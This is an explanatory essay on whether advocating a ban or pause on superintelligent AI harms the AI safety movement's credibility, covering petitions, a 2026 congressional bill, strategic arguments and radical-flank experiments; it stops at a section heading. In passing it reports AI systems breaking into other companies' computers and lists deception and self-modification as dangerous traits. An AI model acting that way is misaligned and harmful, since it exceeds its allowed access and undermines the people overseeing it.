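# Does Calling for a Ban on Advanced AI Cost the AI Safety Movement Credibility and Influence?

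## What is being demanded, by whom, and what is in dispute

Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have asked companies and governments to stop building the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI), whether for a few months or permanently. They fear that such systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. Much of the pressure comes from the AI safety movement, the researchers, campaigners, funders and policy groups working to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. By 2026 the demand also had sponsors in the United States Congress.

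The AI safety movement is divided over whether to call for a ban. Some members worry that doing so alienates lawmakers, scientists and voters, and uses up trust they need to win smaller rules on testing or incident reporting. Others reply that smaller rules look more reasonable and pass more easily once somebody has asked for much more. This dispute is about the political effects of asking for a ban, so a person can believe the world needs one and still think it foolish to ask for it this year.

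### Terms

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Companies do not sell it yet. Many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building it within a decade, according to the preamble to a 2025 petition, which the blogger Zvi reprints in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. President Donald Trump announced in September 2026 that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Voters who hear of a "superintelligence ban" may now picture a much broader ban than its sponsors do.

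A ban is a legal prohibition on building some class of AI, either permanent or in force until stated conditions hold. For example, two members of Congress proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in September 2026. A pause is a halt to frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems of the day) meant to end after a set time or once rules exist. The best-known example is the six-month halt requested in a March 2023 open letter.

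Modest measures let frontier development continue under rules such as transparency, testing, audits and incident reporting. On the day the congressional ban proposal became public, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publish guidelines for the safe use of AI agents, which Common Dreams notes would be voluntary for companies. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would test advanced AI through a federal evaluation program under the Department of Energy.

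A pause can restrict AI development sooner than a ban, even though "ban" sounds harsher. A pause stops work in the laboratories on the day it takes effect, whereas a ban on superintelligence leaves this year's products alone if it covers only systems that do not yet exist. The distinction is also not sharp, because a pause that waits for rules that never come is as permanent in practice as a ban with conditions that nobody can meet.

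### Three demands

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* was published in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the labs to do this voluntarily, and they wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Drafters later copied these lines into a draft bill on data centers (U.S. Senate, 2026).

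The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 made a stronger demand in a much shorter text. In a single sentence, its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until most scientists agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gave reasons ranging from lost jobs and civil liberties to national security and extinction, and added that AI tools short of superintelligence could do a great deal of good. By the definitions above, this is a conditional ban. The sentence contains no threshold of computing power, no penalty, and no procedure for deciding when scientists agree or the public has consented, so people who have quite different laws in mind can sign it.

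Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, turned the demand into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In a press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors cited recent accidents in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems, as all three companies had acknowledged. They also quoted the companies' earlier promises to stop or delay work if their models outran their safeguards, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

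The definition of superintelligence narrowed between the September 3 summary and the bill. The summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill raises this threshold to beating human performance in most domains or tasks. The difference is large, since a machine that equals people at many things is a much nearer prospect than one that surpasses them at most things. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

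The prohibition also covers systems well below superintelligence. The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the bill would outlaw models the leading labs have already built, because its sponsors had announced that current models can automate research and hack into computers. The objection looks right on the wording of the clause. Casar has stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, which is also true, because a system with none of the six traits and a small enough training run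 would stay legal.

The ban would come with a pause on systems whose training takes 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before public release. Individuals who break the prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence someone built, and the United States would seek agreements to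 prevent its development abroad.

The Act combines a ban, a pause and a licensing system, and people can accept one part while rejecting another. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, did so within hours of the announcement. He wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) that the country certainly needs an AI agency and may need a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but he opposed a permanent and unilateral ban.

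Other demands are related to the bill, and some are narrower. In March 2026 Sanders had introduced a U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop new building until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republicans. British lawmakers also have a bill, Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

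### Who asks for what

The Future of Life Institute organized both petitions and is the best-known institution behind the demand for a prohibition. PauseAI, an advocacy group that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general systems and an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives in Congress consider the ban a top priority for the legislature and for possible Democratic presidential candidates. Some employees at the AI companies have joined them. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who spoke only for himself. The same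 report gave the Act little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

Others want the industry to continue under rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Gottheimer, Lawler and Hawley have proposed the federal bills described above. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. The heads of several leading labs, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have also called for more government oversight.

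These camps overlap. Three weeks before the bill appeared, Steinhauser urged Trump and President Xi Jinping of China to strike an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end reckless competition in AI, which is a bold request. Marcus fits neither camp.

### What evidence could settle

Whether ban advocacy "costs credibility" is too coarse a question to test. Credibility is the degree to which an audience believes a group's claims and trusts its judgment, and a group has several audiences. The dispute comes apart into six claims, each of which some observation could count against:

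- (a) Ban advocacy lowers lawmakers' trust in the AI safety movement. If so, legislators and their staff should become less willing to meet its members, cite them or take drafting advice from them.
- (b) It lowers researchers' trust, above all in machine learning, where expert agreement gives the warnings much of their weight.
- (c) It lowers the public's trust. An experimenter can show some people a demand for a ban and others a milder demand, at random, and ask both groups what they think of the speaker.
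- (d) It polarizes the issue, so that opinion on AI regulation sorts along party lines where it did not before.
- (e) It makes modest measures harder to pass, because opponents and undecided legislators come to see a testing bill as the first step towards a shutdown.
- (f) It makes modest measures easier to pass, because the same testing bill now looks like the sensible middle.

Only one of the last two claims can be right about the net effect on a given bill, but a bill can show both effects, on different legislators. The first three claims don't settle which one is right. A senator may think the people at PauseAI absurd and vote for an audit requirement because it is so much less than they want. That senator has lost trust in one group and helped the cause of another, which raises the question of whether demanding a ban hurts only those who demand it or everyone who works on AI safety.

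Timing complicates all six, because a demand might ruin a bill's chances this session but make a stronger bill thinkable in five years. The 2023 letter also followed the release of a startling new model, and the 2026 bill followed a summer of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers. If trust or legislation changed afterwards, those events alone may have caused the change.

### Demand, tactics and tone

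People who complain about "extreme" AI activism can mean a group's demand, its tactics or its tone. The demand is the policy the group asks for, the tactics are the means it uses, such as an open letter, a bill, a lawsuit or a blockade of an office door, and the tone is its language. These vary independently. The 2025 Statement makes a drastic demand through a petition, the mildest of tactics, in flat and careful prose. Sanders and Casar make a similar demand through ordinary legislative means, but they write of "AI oligarchs" in their press release. A group could also block a road to demand something as modest as incident reporting.

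The distinction matters because evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. An experiment finding that people dislike activists who block traffic would not show whether they would also dislike a professor who calmly recommends a prohibition. Most ban advocacy so far has been closer to the professor's approach.

The warning that AI could cause human extinction is also distinct from the demand for a ban. In May 2023 hundreds of experts, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They did not ask for any particular law. Someone who finds talk of extinction ridiculous will think less of these signatories too, and that loss of credibility would have nothing to do with a ban.

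Reactions to a demand can also depend on who makes it. A Republican senator who votes against the Sanders-Casar bill may be rejecting a ban, a new cabinet department, 20-year prison sentences or Bernie Sanders, and we can't tell which from the vote alone. Marcus's reaction is more informative, though it is small evidence. On September 3 he saw both a post in which Sanders asked for an immediate global pause and a proposal in which Sanders also asked for a permanent ban. He was content with the post but opposed the proposal. He was therefore objecting to the demand, since the speaker and the day were the same.

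## The arguments for and against asking for a ban

Others before Marcus had wanted AI restrained but objected to a particular way of asking for it. In autumn 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, hosted a written debate on pausing AI. The participating researchers, forecasters and activists all thought the technology was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was and whether it would help.

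In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander sorted the views in a debate about pausing AI into five positions. Some participants wanted a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous, short enough that China could not overtake the West. David Manheim and Thomas Larsen wanted development to wait for a regulator that could vet new models, Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, and Nora Belrose opposed any pause. The organizers could not find anyone to argue for the fifth position, the simple six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute had requested in a letter that March, though many of the participants had signed the letter.

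The letter's call for a six-month pause faced practical objections. The companies probably needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI might advance suddenly when it ended, and the most careful companies would lose ground to the least careful. Alexander concluded that the letter was a watered-down compromise, which people signed to show support for one of the positions it fell between. A signatory might have been embarrassed if a lawmaker had taken the demand literally and asked, "Why six months?"

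Manheim came away thinking that many opponents had objected to something other than what supporters proposed, and that the disagreement was mostly about predictions and very little about values. The political dispute is also mostly about predictions. Both sides want lawmakers to take the danger seriously, but they disagree about how lawmakers, voters and companies will react to calls for a ban.

### Political capital

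One argument against asking for a ban now is that it uses up political capital, the limited goodwill and attention that a group can draw on to get a policy adopted. Every request to a lawmaker uses some, and a failed request gets nothing in return. On this view, a halt would be worth most later, when AI is closer to being dangerous and researchers have better models to study. Advocates who demand one now may find that nobody is listening to them by then.

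*Explaining the Joke*, an essay by a PauseAI member, lists this objection and the related claim that campaigning is wasted effort until a "warning shot", an AI failure too serious to deny, changes people's minds. It answers that people will interpret a warning shot through what they already believe. American liberals tend to see AI as another tool of greedy corporations, and conservatives see a race against China. The longer people hold these views, the more easily they will fit new evidence into them. Delay also lets the economy grow dependent on AI, as it did on fossil fuels.

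The two sides disagree about whether repeated requests for a ban use up goodwill or build it. One commenter on *AI pause*, an essay arguing for an early halt, considered the precedent of Covid lockdowns, which became unpopular after the first. The commenter thought it a poor guide because lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, while a pause in AI research would disrupt almost nobody's. Another difference is that people turned against lockdowns after living under them, whereas a request that Congress ignores inconveniences almost nobody.

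People and organizations also have their own political capital. A volunteer handing out PauseAI leaflets does not make it harder for a think tank to get meetings with congressional staff, unless the staff see the two as one movement.

### Crying wolf

An alarm that seems false could do more lasting damage. *We're not ready* (2023) says that training even slightly larger models adds to the danger, but warns that calling for an immediate pause could lead governments to enact a partial one full of gaps. If people then decided that the pause's advocates had "cried wolf", development could resume faster than ever. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus similarly warns that people who keep announcing that artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person across most tasks) is about to arrive may not be believed when it does.

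Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how trust could fall. All the numbers in this example are invented. A lawmaker is 60% sure that a group is reliable when the group raises an alarm. If the group is reliable, the lawmaker thinks there is a 40% chance that the next two years will be quiet anyway. If it is unreliable, the chance of two quiet years is 80%. Two quiet years follow, and the lawmaker's trust becomes

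(0.60 × 0.40) / (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.24 / 0.56 ≈ 43%.

Suppose visible incidents follow instead. They had a 60% chance if the group was reliable and a 20% chance if it was not, so trust rises to

(0.60 × 0.60) / (0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.36 / 0.44 ≈ 82%.

The lawmaker expects a 56% chance of quiet and a 44% chance of incidents. Weighted by those chances, the two later levels of trust average exactly 60%, where the lawmaker began. This always happens under Bayes' rule, because people who expected the evidence to lower their trust would have lowered it already. A lawmaker who follows the rule therefore expects that the alarm could raise or lower trust but will not change it on average.

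Raising the alarm can still be a bad gamble for the group. If the lawmaker meets only groups they consider more than 50% likely to be reliable, a group rated at 60% keeps its access by staying quiet but has a 56% chance of losing it by raising the alarm. If the lawmaker would sponsor a bill only for a group rated at 75% or more, the group can reach that level only by raising the alarm, which succeeds 44% of the time. On these assumptions, a group with good access has reason to be cautious, while a group that nobody listens to has much less to lose.

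A group risks less trust if it words its warning carefully. If the group had said that the danger might take ten years to appear, two years without it might be 70% likely even if the group was reliable, and trust would fall only to 57%. A demand for a ban doesn't need to include a date, and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence doesn't give one. The risk of seeming to raise a false alarm therefore comes mainly from forecasts, and a group that makes alarming forecasts faces that risk even if it asks only for audits.

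Applying this model to real lawmakers would require knowing how far they trust these groups now, what they think the groups predicted, how likely they consider a quiet spell in either case, and what they count as an incident. Some may see the 2026 break-ins by AI systems as confirmation of the warnings, and others as ordinary security failures.

### Guilt by association

A radical flank is the part of a movement whose demands or tactics are more extreme than those of the rest. Assimilation happens when an audience lumps the moderates together with that flank and so judges them as more extreme. Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), argued that AI safety is unusually exposed to assimilation. Few people outside a small circle of experts know the field well, so a noisy protest may be the first they hear of it. The field also has opponents who will blame all of it for any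 activist's blunder. And because activists and policy groups often share funders, a policy group can't easily say that it has no connection to the activists.

Much research on environmental protest suggests that vocal activists can help moderates when the audience sees the two as clearly distinct. Leicht accepts this but doubts that AI groups can keep that distance. Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause whose case appears below, thinks that fringe groups give moderates more room. Their disagreement is partly factual, about how well a congressional aide can tell PauseAI from a think tank. Researchers have tested whether radicals make moderates seem more extreme or more reasonable in other movements, and a later section describes what they found.

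Leicht's second worry is that organized campaigning makes real public concern look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks they did so because they believed the opposition, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, came from ordinary voters. If safety funders had already built a movement on the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the calls to Congress as manufactured. He gives no example of a vote lost this way, but he reports that senior administration officials already dismiss input they can trace to the major safety funders.

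He also thinks popular movements are bad at changing their demands. Experts can drop a proposal when the technology changes, but people who have marched for it may feel betrayed. For example, he said a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already be unworkable, as would a training threshold of around 10^25 operations, which Sanders and Casar put in their bill a year later.

Much of this is an objection to mass movements and applies only indirectly to a ban. A scientist can recommend a ban to a Senate committee without organizing local chapters that populists could capture. Leicht connects movements to bans by arguing that transparency rules and whistleblower protections are too dull to rally anyone, so a movement will look for a bigger demand.

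### Looking safe

An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab, who favored a conditional pause in the 2023 debate, was more worried about the companies than about Congress. Companies care what the public thinks, but the public can't judge technical safety research, so a company under pressure will fund whatever looks safe from outside. In the worst case, it replaces its safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff. Politicians are also tempted to favor what looks safe. The researcher imagined voters turning against the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Regulators would then make that method burdensome, and the labs would switch to letting AI systems improve themselves, which would be much more dangerous.

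This researcher thought that most of the best safety work happens inside the leading companies. Someone who thinks that work is already mostly for show will not mind losing it. Companies would also find it harder to fake compliance with a ban than with a plea to take safety seriously, because a company either trains the forbidden model or does not. But a campaign that fails to win a ban can still give companies a stronger reason to look responsible. Finding out whether this has happened would require comparing what companies spent on safety research and on publicity before and after public pressure rose.

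### Overton's window and the popular version

Advocates of a ban often say they are moving the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can support without losing office. Joseph Overton came up with the idea in the mid-1990s while working at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. He was answering prospective donors who asked why they should fund a think tank when only politicians can pass laws. According to the Mackinac Center, he replied that politicians can pass only what the public is ready for. He also made a cardboard brochure with a sliding window, but it was too expensive to produce, according to the center's *Larry Reed and Joe Lehman on the Overton Window and Joe Overton*. His colleagues named the idea after him when he died in a plane crash in 2003.

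Overton arranged the possible policies on an issue in order, from the most government intervention to the least. At any time voters accept some range, or window, of neighboring policies, and politicians who want to keep their seats choose from within it. Supporters of a policy outside the window must persuade people that it is good before it can be adopted. In Overton's favorite example, given by Russell (2006), no politician in 1980s Michigan could seriously consider charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. As people learned about such schools elsewhere, supporting them became politically safe, and restricting home schooling later became risky. Lehman (2009), a colleague of Overton's, adds that politicians rarely move the window themselves and instead react to changes in society that have already happened.

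In popular use, the Overton window moves by a different mechanism, called contrast. An outrageous demand makes a bold proposal look moderate, and people judge the proposal's supporters as more reasonable when they compare them with a more extreme group. The New Republic traced this change of meaning in 2016. Conservative bloggers had praised the window as a strategy ten years earlier. In 2010 the broadcaster Glenn Beck published a best-selling thriller about it, in which a character explains that his side puts a false extreme at each end of a debate to make the middle look moderate. By 2016 commentators were using the idea to explain Donald Trump.

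The columnist Matthew Yglesias calls this version a mutant in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* (2021). He admits that an extreme proposal can make a milder one look moderate. Joe Biden's 2020 health plan would have looked aggressively liberal in 2012, but it seemed fairly moderate after Bernie Sanders had campaigned for single-payer insurance, in which the government pays everyone's medical bills. Yglesias thinks this contrast worked because single-payer is a sensible policy that Canada already has. In his view, "Abolish the police" didn't help milder police reforms in the same way, and Democratic leaders began to avoid the whole subject. These are single episodes with many causes, and he chose them to make his point. They still suggest a hypothesis worth testing, that contrast helps only when the audience finds the extreme proposal respectable.

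Most people who call for a ban on superintelligence sincerely want one, so they are doing what Overton recommended, but his method is slow. Yglesias notes that same-sex marriage was close to unthinkable in 1991 and still not electorally viable in 2003, and he considers that an unusually fast change. Many supporters of a ban think they have less time than that.

The New Republic doubted that the country still had a single Overton window, the range of policies voters will accept. If Republican and Democratic voters accept different ranges, a demand for a ban could help an audit law's chances with one party and hurt them with the other. Contrast also differs from anchoring, in which a first demand pulls the final settlement toward it. Anchoring requires two sides already bargaining, and Yglesias points out that nobody wants to bargain with people whose ideas seem senseless.

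### Attention

A demand for a ban is easy to understand and repeat. The anonymous lab researcher, who disliked public campaigns, guessed that a public message has room for about five words, and admitted that this favors calling for a plain pause over calling for one that depends on test results. If reporters and voters talk about the ban, legislators may take up AI bills they would otherwise have ignored.

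Attention has backfired on the movement before, though. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that activists who wanted to slow AI have so far only sped it up. *Explaining the Joke* accepts part of this history: early safety advocates told rich, power-hungry people how powerful a superintelligence would be, and some of them wanted one. Marcus thinks governments drew the same lesson. But most of those early advocates described AI's power without asking for a ban. People who hear about the power and the proposed ban together might react differently, and this history doesn't show how.

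Attention can also make a bill more likely to come up but less likely to pass once it does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a modest bill such as an incident-reporting law has a 0.30 chance of reaching the agenda and then a 0.50 chance of passing. Its overall chance of becoming law is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. If ban advocacy raises the chance of reaching the agenda to 0.40, the bill is better off as long as its chance of passing after that stays above 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375. If that chance falls to 0.45, the overall chance rises to 0.18. If it falls to 0.30, the overall chance drops to 0.12.

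The result depends heavily on how much extra attention the ban brings. If the chance of reaching the agenda rises only to 0.33, a loss of more than about 4.5 points afterward outweighs the gain. Judging the effect on a real bill requires estimating both how much ban advocacy raises its chance of a hearing or a vote and how much it lowers the support it gets there. News coverage and hearing schedules provide evidence about the first, and votes and legislators' stated reasons provide evidence about the second.

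The proportion of bills on the agenda that pass can be misleading here. If there are 100 bills like this one, 30 might reach the agenda before the campaign and 15 become law. After the campaign, the same 30 reach the agenda and 15 still pass, but 10 weaker bills also reach it and 2 of those pass. The success rate falls from 50% to 42.5%, even though two more bills have become law. The calculation also treats every version of a bill as equally good, so a campaign that leads Congress to pass fewer but stronger bills could still be worthwhile.

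### A constituency

Holly Elmore, who has led protests at Meta's San Francisco office, argued in the 2023 debate for taking the demand to the public. She said safety advocates had specialized in the "inside game" of working with companies and officials and had neglected outside pressure, even though the public in most Western countries already disliked AI. She called for a global, indefinite pause, which would put the burden on companies to prove their products are safe. Voters would not have to design the policy, since legislatures exist to work out the details. In her experience in animal advocacy, the existence of radical vegans made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get into institutions.

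The mechanism works only if some lawmakers privately share the concern but hold back because acting on it is politically risky, visible support from voters reduces that risk, and a simple demand can organize those voters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) likewise assumes that politicians respond to what they think constituents want, and proposes starting from economic grievances people already have. *Explaining the Joke* even suggests, based on some interviews, that five to ten personal letters could change a legislator's position on a new issue.

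Critics doubt that such a constituency would push for the right thing. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, people fighting a local data center and researchers who study the singularity. Leicht adds that a legislator can satisfy voters who want "AI regulation" with a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk. The anonymous researcher feared deadlock because governments sometimes act more easily on issues that few people are fighting over.

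Elmore conceded that publicity might politicize the issue. Her nightmare was that Trump would endorse a pause and everyone who dislikes him would turn against it overnight. But she thought AI would become political whatever advocates did, so staying quiet would only leave the industry's account unchallenged. Sanders has since taken up the demand, and the danger now is that people who dislike him will turn against it.

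### Honesty

Some people call for a ban because they think hiding that they want one is wrong and ultimately foolish. Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signs as Gabe made this argument in 2023. They had met many people in AI safety who privately thought progress toward artificial general intelligence should stop, but who publicly endorsed responsible scaling policies, under which companies keep building larger models subject to safety conditions. Outsiders naturally concluded that the field did not want a stop. Leahy and Gabe call it lying to hide a belief when this will predictably mislead people. They add that the silence hurts those who do speak, because companies can then describe them as a fringe.

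Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 because it might pass, without deceiving anyone, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another asked whether most people at the labs and funders support a stop. If they don't, Leahy and Gabe are mistaking disagreement for concealment. Both replies seem right, and they limit Leahy and Gabe's argument to people who want a ban but let others think they don't.

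Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants AI development halted. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that advocates are trusted less when they conceal how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who believes everyone may die but asks for annual safety reports sounds "fishy", he writes, and listeners start looking for the real motive. They may suspect the aim is to protect large companies from competition. Soares once had dinner with an elected official and some safety advocates. The boldest thing the advocates would say was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence could wipe humanity out and that this might start within three years.

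His other evidence comes from collecting endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. Soares admits that the sample is filtered. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so publicly. Praising a book is also not the same as supporting a ban. He and a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California safety bill, drew opposite lessons from the bill's failure, and he concedes that the failure could not settle their disagreement.

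Soares defends blunt content but says that an arrogant tone can still cause a backlash. His argument also gives people who think a ban is unwise no reason to demand one. For those who do want a ban, it would be useful to have evidence of how a moderate group's standing changes when lawmakers learn that its staff privately favor a halt. Lawmakers might feel deceived or regard it as ordinary politics.

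### Working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is more concerned with how advocates' work affects their thinking than with how they look to others. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he calls people who seek burdensome restrictions on AI radicals, and people who seek safety improvements that take companies little effort moderates. He counts himself a moderate. The people he tries to persuade work at AI companies and know the subject well, so they notice when he bluffs or makes a weak argument. He makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them. Radicals, he says, mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they must catch. They therefore spend their time thinking about what is persuasive, and he often finds them sloppy.

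Shlegeris adds several caveats to this argument. He agrees that dealing with AI companies can make moderates too friendly to them, and he thinks working inside one carries substantial risks. He is excited about many radical projects. He also says that better habits of thought do not show that the moderates' strategy is right.

Yudkowsky replied that being a moderate distorts judgment in another way, because people who want to sound reasonable choose beliefs that sound reasonable. He cited two reports associated with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. One put the median date for human-level AI around 2050, and the other put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. He considered both estimates absurd in hindsight. He accepted corrections from others on the date of the first report and on a figure he had attributed to the second. Another commenter pointed out that a person can hold extreme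 beliefs and still pursue moderate strategies, which is mostly what Shlegeris was recommending.

Another critic compared the argument to praising the ground under a streetlight as a good place to look for lost keys. In the critic's view, moderates get quick, accurate feedback because they ask easier questions, such as which inexpensive precaution a company might adopt. Radicals ask the harder question of how to fundamentally change the governance of AI, which nobody can answer quickly. A defender of Shlegeris replied that both camps still have to judge how dangerous AI is and how fast it is improving, and that practice with informed critics could help them do so.

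This matters for credibility because the lawmaker in the first worked example was trying to guess whether a group is reliable. If campaigning for a ban makes people careless, the group becomes less reliable, and an attentive lawmaker will eventually be right to trust it less. Shlegeris offers his own experience as evidence. A better test would compare dated predictions by radicals and moderates on the same questions.

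## Experiments and field studies on radical factions

Leicht and Elmore disagree about what happens to moderate groups when a more radical one appears beside them. Social scientists call the change in the moderates' support a radical flank effect, positive if support rises and negative if it falls. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term while studying the American civil rights movement. For decades, most of the evidence came from histories of movements, where cause and effect are hard to tell apart. Radicals may win support for moderates, but activists may also turn radical because the moderates are already getting all the attention. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding at random who hears about the radicals.

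### Radical aims and radical methods

The best-known experiments are in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). The two studies, one on animal rights and one on climate, had 2,772 participants, recruited online. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. Participants read that one group, the flank, had either a moderate or a radical agenda and, independently, used either moderate or radical tactics. Everyone read the same description of the other group, which was moderate, so any difference in how people rated it had to come from what they had read about the flank.

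In the animal rights study, the flank wanted either to improve conditions on factory farms or to "completely end human consumption of animals". Its members either marched peacefully and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails on streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In the climate study, the flank wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched, or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

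Radical tactics helped the moderates. In the animal rights study, support for them averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about radical tactics, and 5.01 among the rest. In the climate study the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 on a 100-point scale. Participants also rated the moderates' own tactics as less radical after reading about the blood or the stones, which is what contrast predicts. Republicans and Democrats reacted in much the same way. The gains were small, about 0.14 standard deviations in both studies. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.)

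A radical agenda had no such effect and left support for the moderates almost unchanged (P = 0.717 in the animal rights study and P = 0.707 in the climate study). P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the agenda had no effect. People in the animal rights study did identify more with the moderates after reading about a radical agenda, but people in the climate study did not.

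Support for the radical faction itself did fall in the animal rights study, from 4.46 to 2.53, when the faction wanted to end meat-eating altogether. This agenda reduced support by about twice as much as radical tactics, which lowered it from 3.94 to 2.99.

Most supporters of a ban have a radical agenda but use lawful tactics, so the main result about property damage and violence does not apply to them. The third row of this table matches them most closely.

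| Flank's agenda and tactics | Support for moderates, animal rights (7-point scale) | Support for moderates, climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Compared with the first row, a drastic demand made peacefully was associated with a gain for the moderates of 0.22 points in the animal rights study and 1.8 in the climate study. Chance could easily explain both. If the four sets of participants were about equal in size, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly -0.1 to 0.5 points on animal rights and from -2 to 5.5 on climate. These results give little support to the claim that demanding a ban makes an audit law's backers look reasonable. They also give little support to the fear of guilt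 by association, because a loss of more than about two points out of 100 would be hard to reconcile with the climate data.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics mattered more than aims because outsiders trust what a group has done more than a mission statement it wrote to look good. The size of the differences may also have played a part. Participants rated the peaceful and violent tactics 46 points apart on the 100-point scale, but the two climate agendas only 26 points apart. A demand that seemed more extreme than ending fossil fuels in a year might still produce contrast or assimilation.

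### Later experiments

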